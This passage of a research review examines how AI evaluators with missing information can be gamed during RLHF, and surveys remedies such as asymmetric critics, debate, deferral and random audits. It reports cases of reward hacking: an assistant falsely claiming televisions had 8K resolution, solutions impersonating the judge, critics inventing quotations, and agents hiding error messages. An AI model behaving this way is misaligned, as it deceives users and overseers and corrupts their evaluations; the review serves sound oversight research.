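The story results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for this task were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. They could therefore reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it against the story. The policy was given only the beginning of each story, which didn't contain the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. In re-runs of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

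Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they withheld the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. It didn't decline as it had in the original experiment, so withholding the stories was not enough to reproduce that result.

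That last result is less reassuring than it may appear. They counted reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, but a policy that starts at chance on two-way questions has little room to fall. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their results don't show whether the arguments became more convincing. The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long text in limited time.

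Whether or not this was intended, the reward model in the story experiment lacked the deciding information. When the experiment was re-run with the full stories, the same method gained 23 percentage points of accuracy, which shows how much was lost without them. The programming results are better evidence that people's approval can rise without correctness. Some programming tasks were also cut short, and the limit on output length may have favoured dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

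### Raters who learn what happened next

A rater who judges advice as soon as they read it has to predict its consequences, and the advice can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting raters learn the outcome first. They trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features, such as a television's resolution, but the customer could not see the table. The customer had one requirement and chose among three products or bought nothing. The true utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

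A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the ratings came after a simulated purchase, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant said that no option met the requirement.

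Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
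| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants got nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. A rater who can't see the products therefore has a large blind spot, and it's in the direction the theory predicts, since the assistant could see what the customer couldn't.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes can be imperfect as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said about the product, because then the assistant can't improve its rating by describing the product falsely. Errors in the simulation still cause errors in the ratings, but exaggeration doesn't make them larger.

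The setting also makes it easier to learn from better-informed labels. The outcome depends mostly on the product's features and the customer's choice, and the assistant can see those features. The assistant can therefore learn that false claims lead to bad ratings.

### Judges that see an answer without its source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* comes closest to isolating the effect of missing information, because Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho changed only what a judge could see. Besides balanced accuracy, they measured how well judges located errors that people had marked in answers based on retrieved documents. They used F1, which combines the share of marked errors a judge found with the share of errors it reported that were correct. A perfect judge scores 1. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the documents, while a mid-tier judge with them scored 0.336.

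Without the documents, the judges tended to flag correct text. They flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the documents. On news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. The judge found slightly fewer of the real errors when it had the article, so its main problem without it was treating correct statements as unsupported.

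More context didn't always help. The judge of news summaries flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the article alone, and 70% when it also had a correct human-written summary. A good summary leaves out many true things, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from it as false. A reference answer did improve the judge on questions with a single correct answer. An overseer who relies on one reference summary could mark accurate sentences as errors, and an evaluator trained on those labels would learn to do the same. Kumar and colleagues didn't test such training.

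One experiment tested what happens when a model revises its answers in response to a judge's criticism. The prompts included requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A model answered each prompt, a judge criticised the answer, the model revised it, and the program checked the revision. For these prompts, the judge with missing information saw only the answer, not the instructions. The same experiment gave weaker results on questions and arithmetic problems.

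| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the missing material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The models met fewer requirements when they followed the uninformed judge's advice than when they got no advice. They fixed about as many failures with the judge's reports (90) as without them (98), but the reports led them to break 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without reports. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else.

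Errors in the same direction should accumulate over repeated revisions, and they did. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round of revision, 70.6% after two, and 68.3% after three. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the harm by about 60%.

Because a judge that never sees the instructions is unrealistic, Kumar and colleagues also tested one that saw the user's request with only the checkable requirements removed, as if those were in a system prompt that the judge didn't receive. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. A judge from another company also made the answers worse when it lacked the instructions. But on the questions, the uninformed judge harmed the answers no more than a bare request to revise did, within the margin of error. On arithmetic, the bare request did by far the most damage, so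 not all of the harm in these experiments comes from missing information.

These judges followed prompts and had no training on privileged labels, and the models revised their answers without being trained on the judge's scores. The study therefore supports the claim that missing information leads to one-sided errors, but it doesn't measure what happens when a policy trains against judges that make such errors. Its broader theory also did poorly. Kumar and colleagues wrote down and then tested 81 predictions, of which 32 met the bar they had set, and most of the numerical ones failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check their dates. The harm from uninformed feedback on the requirements is among the better-supported results, because a program did the scoring and the effect recurred in repeated runs with two judges.

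## Ways to use hidden information without misleading the evaluator

A developer can avoid training the evaluator to reproduce labels that depend on information it lacks. The developer can use the overseer's extra information during training and then discard it, withhold it from the overseer, or give it to the evaluator. The developer can also reserve it for cases where the evaluator is unsure, or for random checks.

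### Giving the answer to a value estimator that is later discarded

In reinforcement learning, a policy writes a response, receives a reward $R$, and becomes more or less likely to write the same tokens again. The size of the change for each token depends on the advantage, $R-V$, where $V$ is a prediction of the reward from the text so far. Subtracting $V$ makes training less noisy, because a success on an easy problem then counts for less than a success on a hard one. The model that predicts $V$ is called a value estimator, or critic. The critic is used only during training, so it can read information that the policy will never have. Researchers call this asymmetric actor-critic.

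Hidden information in $V$ doesn't change what the policy learns on average. Let $h$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $z$ the hidden information, and $\pi_\theta(a|h)$ the policy's probability for the token, which depends on its weights $\theta$. The part of the average update that comes from $V$ is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|h)\,V(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|h)=V(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|h)=V(h,z)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

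The first step uses $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The result holds even if $V$ is a poor prediction.

The proof requires that $z$ reveal nothing about which token the policy will choose, beyond what $h$ already reveals. A reference answer written in advance meets this condition, but the hidden-test result for the current attempt doesn't, because it depends on the tokens the policy writes next. A value estimator given this result would predict $R$ exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

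*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for the case where a model also estimates how good each action is. It shows that this value estimator can use any signal that depends on the state of the environment, whereas earlier theory had assumed that it receives the full state. The signal can even be the action an expert would take, which lets the policy benefit from the expert without imitating it and so avoids the imitation gap.

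A value estimator can predict success more accurately if it sees the worked solution. Suppose half of a set of unfinished solutions contain an error that an ordinary estimator can't detect. The sound ones go on to succeed 90% of the time and the faulty ones 10%. The ordinary estimator predicts 0.5 for all of them, with an average squared error of 0.25. An estimator that sees the worked solution can predict 0.9 for the sound ones and 0.1 for the faulty ones, which reduces the error to 0.09.

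*Le Critique* tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. The value estimator received the correct answer in two experiments on short reasoning problems and the solved grid in one on Sudoku. In a fourth, on predicting what programs do, it received three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. The policy reached a higher reward than with an ordinary value estimator in all four experiments. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. These rewards are from training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies would do on new problems.

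Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found signs of overfitting when they gave the value estimator the reference answers to a small set of 1,460 mathematics problems. Training was faster, and the policy's score on a separate competition rose faster at first, but that score peaked earlier than it did without the answers and then declined. On about 40,300 problems, the answers improved both training and the competition score. In a third experiment, where a judge scored responses with a rubric, showing the rubric to the value estimator improved its predictions but not the policy.

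The proof above doesn't strictly cover the run on the small dataset, because Qi and colleagues replaced part of the final reward in each advantage with the value estimator's own later predictions. This is a common way to reduce noise, but errors in those predictions can bias the policy's updates. Even unbiased updates only favour whatever earns reward on the training problems, and a policy that learns faster on a small dataset starts to memorise it sooner.

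Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, compared this use of a worked solution with self-distillation. Their method gives the solution to the value estimator and also lets a teacher model that sees a hint adjust some of the policy's updates by at most 20%. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 29.8% |
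| Ordinary value estimator | 50.6% | 31.6% |
| Self-distillation | 34.8% | 23.7% |
| VASPO | 53.2% | 33.4% |

The same solutions improved the policy in one method and severely damaged it in the other. Most of the gain in mathematics came from giving the solutions to the value estimator. On four of the six sets, Qwen3-4B averaged 53.5% with an ordinary value estimator, 55.7% when the estimator was given the solution, and 56.3% when the teacher also adjusted the updates. On logic puzzles, giving the estimator the solution added only half a point by itself.

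Access to the solution made the value estimator less accurate near the start of a response and more accurate near the end, perhaps because the first few lines contain little to compare with it. The ordinary estimator was also better calibrated.

These methods help a developer who already has a reward and wants to train a policy. They don't produce an evaluator the developer can use, because the developer discards the only model that learned to read the hidden information. They could still help to train a judge that writes out its reasoning, although none of these studies tried this. Such a judge is itself a policy, and its reward could be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If only the value estimator saw the answer key, the judge would earn reward for redoing a calculation, whereas a teacher with the key never has to demonstrate that calculation. This could help to close a computation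 gap, but not an information gap.

### Labelling what the evidence supports

A developer can also withhold the information from the overseer, who then sees only what the evaluator will see and labels whether that evidence supports the output. This is a label of justification rather than a label of truth, which records whether the output is right. A label of justification depends only on $x$, so the information gap is zero by definition.

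*WebGPT* (2021) describes labels of this kind. OpenAI's model searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers, and people judged whether the quotations supported the claims. This is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary technical claim is true. Clear instructions are also easier to write for this task, so people agree with each other more often.

Whether an agent gains by hiding information depends heavily on the exact question the overseer asks. In the earlier example of 1,000 coding attempts, an overseer who asks whether anything in the transcript looks wrong will pass all 600 clean logs, including the 60 from failed attempts, so an agent can still gain by discarding its error messages. An overseer who asks whether the transcript shows the fix working will reject a log with no test output, so an agent loses by hiding its results.

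Neither question catches a failure that leaves no trace. If the agent ran sensible tests and they passed, its work is justified even if a hidden test fails. *WebGPT* also acknowledges that its procedure rewards a model for choosing references that people find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly. An overseer who sees only the chosen quotations can't tell what the model left out.

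Research on human judgment suggests that an informed overseer would find it difficult to supply these labels by ignoring the extra information. Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated both what they would have known without being told and what other people had known beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025.

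Knowing the outcome can also affect how people rate a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

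If an informed overseer makes the same mistake, the information gap returns. Suppose the overseer has seen the test results and decides that 20 of the 60 failures with clean logs "should have been obvious", though their logs look like the other clean logs. The evaluator can't tell those 20 from the rest, so it learns to score every clean log at 580/600, or 0.97, instead of 1. The harm is small here, but it would grow if the overseer wrongly called more of the failures obvious.

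The obvious precaution is to collect the label of justification before the overseer learns the outcome, or from someone who never learns it. This is easy with an AI overseer, because the developer can leave the outcome out of its prompt. The developer can then collect labels of truth separately and look for outputs that were justified but wrong. In the coding example, these would be the 60 failures with clean logs, which the developer could use to decide what further evidence to ask for. This use of paired labels is a suggestion based on the example, not a published method.

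### Bringing the missing evidence to the evaluator

The most direct way to close an information gap is to give the evaluator the missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge the source document helped more than switching to any other judge they tested. An evaluator can also use tools to collect evidence. Suppose it can run a quick test that passes every working attempt and catches 40 of the 60 failures with clean logs. If it accepts only attempts that have clean logs and pass the test, the share of failures among accepted attempts falls from 10% to 3.6%.

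When the evidence is too long or too technical for the evaluator to use, a better-informed model can present the relevant parts, but it may also have a reason to mislead. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual set-up for unequal information, in which both debaters read a long text and the judge sees only what they write about it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

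Relying on a single informed adviser is risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with a single adviser (consultancy) than with a debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage the other side left out.

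Much of the advantage seems to come from this exchange of evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the text. In the paper's own experiments, the judge could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a logic puzzle. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

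The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, so a developer may not need several rounds of argument.

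People and AI judges can respond differently to the same debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated both sides of little-known scientific and technical questions. The debaters had greater knowledge and skill but no private source. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

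A developer who rewards debaters for winning needs to know whether honesty is their better strategy, which a rise in accuracy doesn't show. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures this by comparing an honest model and a lying one. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the honest model's advantage is $\log 0.8-\log 0.6$, or about 0.29. An advantage of zero would mean that lying works as well as honesty. The benchmark can also give the debaters a tool that the judge lacks, such as a calculator.

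Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the clearest evidence on training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, in which the same model also learned to criticise its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and 72.6%.

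But the critic learned to mislead the judge as well. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the policy reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

Another of their experiments tested whether privileged labels could produce a better critic. They used the correct answers to train a model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic that can identify a wrong solution can therefore still fail to convince the evaluator that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

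In theory, extra evidence $e$ can't raise the lowest possible error:

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x,e)]\le E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x)].$$

An ideal evaluator could always ignore $e$, even if a dishonest debater had written it. But the inequality assumes that the evaluator has learned how often such evidence accompanies a correct answer. A judge that has never seen invented quotations may believe them, and a policy in training can find new ways to present evidence faster than the developer updates the judge. Evidence that the evaluator can check for itself, such as a test it runs or a document it retrieves, is harder to abuse.

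### Sending uncertain cases to an informed overseer

When some evidence is too expensive to provide every time, the evaluator can decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to an overseer who has the information. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk, which is its error rate on those cases.

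In the coding example, the ideal evaluator is 90% sure of its verdict on a clean log and 70% sure on a messy one. If it must be at least 80% sure to decide a case, it decides the 600 clean logs and sends the 400 messy ones to an overseer who runs the hidden tests. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 10%. Total mistakes fall from 180 to 60, because the overseer avoids the 120 mistakes the evaluator would have made on the messy logs.

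The remaining 60 are the failures with clean logs, and the evaluator sends none of them to the overseer. The arrangement stops working once the agent learns to discard its error messages, because every log then scores 0.9 and the evaluator sends nothing to the overseer. The evaluator bases its confidence score on the same input as its verdict, so the score can't reflect a problem that leaves no sign in that input.

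Good calibration doesn't prevent such mistakes, so Luo and colleagues train models to rank right answers above wrong ones. The model states its confidence in each answer. Right answers earn a reward and wrong answers a penalty, and both increase with the answer's confidence rank. Among five answers, the reward or penalty is 0.20 for the least confident and 2.28 for the most confident, so the penalty for a mistake is about 11 times as large in the most confident answer as in the least.

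Luo and colleagues found that this method balanced coverage and risk better than training for accuracy or calibration, including on unfamiliar tasks. The method can improve the ranking only when the model's input contains some sign of the error.

Human confidence has similar limits. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments in which people reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but just 27.6% of the judgments remained.

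Deferral works best when the evaluator can detect its own uncertainty, whether that comes from missing information or from a calculation it can't complete. The overseer labels only the cases that the evaluator defers, so any later training on those labels will include no evidence about the evaluator's confident mistakes.

### Auditing accepted cases at random

To find the evaluator's confident mistakes, the overseer has to check some cases that the evaluator would have accepted without help. The overseer must choose these cases at random, because any rule based on the evaluator's score or how the output looks can miss the same cases as the evaluator.

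Suppose 1% of accepted cases contain a certain type of failure. The chance that $n$ random audits all miss it is $0.99^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one example, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

so the developer needs 299 audits. For rare failures, the number is about three divided by the failure rate.

| Share of accepted cases with the failure | Audits for a 95% chance of meeting it |
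|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the overseer recognises every failure. If it recognises only half, a failure that occurs in 1% of cases requires 598 audits. One example also isn't enough to estimate the failure rate, since 299 audited cases would include only about three failures on average.

Common failures take few audits to find. In the coding example, before the agent learns to discard its messages, 10% of accepted attempts fail, so 29 audits are enough. Afterwards, 34% fail and 8 audits are enough. But audits that find no failures apply only to the policy that produced the outputs, so the developer has to audit again if training continues.

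Audited cases also provide labels for retraining the evaluator on the policy's current outputs, which has the advantages described earlier for on-policy reward models. But as in the coding example, retraining corrects only the average score and doesn't help the evaluator tell good attempts from bad ones that look the same.

Audits can do more if they also affect the reward. The following method comes from standard sampling theory, and none of the studies discussed here tested it on evaluators. Suppose the developer audits each output with probability $q$, the evaluator's score is $f$ and the true label is $y$. The reward is

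$$\begin{cases} f+\dfrac{y-f}{q} & \text{if the overseer audits the output}\\[2mm] f & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average reward is $f+q\cdot(y-f)/q=y$, so each output receives its true label on average, even inside a blind spot. For example, if a failed attempt has a clean log, with $f=0.9$ and $y=0$, and $q$ is 5%, it receives 0.9 in 95% of cases and −17.1 in the other 5%. These average to zero, so hiding errors no longer raises the average reward.

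The drawback is that the reward is noisy. For that attempt, its standard deviation is 3.9, on a scale where the true labels are 0 and 1, so training would need many more attempts or more frequent audits. A more accurate evaluator reduces the noise because $y-f$ is then usually small. The developer can also wait until the policy has written its outputs before choosing which to audit, so the policy cannot behave well only when an audit is coming, as it might in a test that it recognises.

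Money spent on audits can't be spent on ordinary training labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels and cheap ones. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a cheap one, produced by a small language model, at $0.10. These prices are invented, and the accurate labels they have in mind would cost far more than $1. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones, and tested it on questions about language and common sense.

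| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget was very small, the model learned more from many cheap labels than from a few accurate ones. A mixture did best at medium budgets, and cheap labels weren't worth buying at large ones. If 90% of the labels are cheap, $257 buys about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones.

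Mallen and Belrose also tried using the accurate labels for the examples where the model was least certain after its first round of training. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. It made no difference at $1,025 or above. Like deferral, this method leaves the model's confident mistakes unchecked.

These results don't apply directly to privileged labels. The small model that supplied the cheap labels was given the same text as the larger one, and the larger one already had much of the knowledge it needed. With coding agents, the cheap label might come from a model that reads the transcript and the accurate one from hidden tests. If that model always passes failed attempts whose logs look clean, another 10,000 of its labels will repeat the mistake. A developer who followed the table on a small budget would buy only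 cheap labels and have no money left to discover the problem. Setting money aside for random audits first, then dividing the rest between cheap and accurate labels, is therefore safer.

Even a large number of audits can miss failures that are rare or that the overseer can't recognise. If one in every 100,000 accepted cases is a failure, it takes about 300,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a single failure might be serious enough to matter. If the overseer's tests or sources have the same fault as the evaluator, no number of audits will reveal it.
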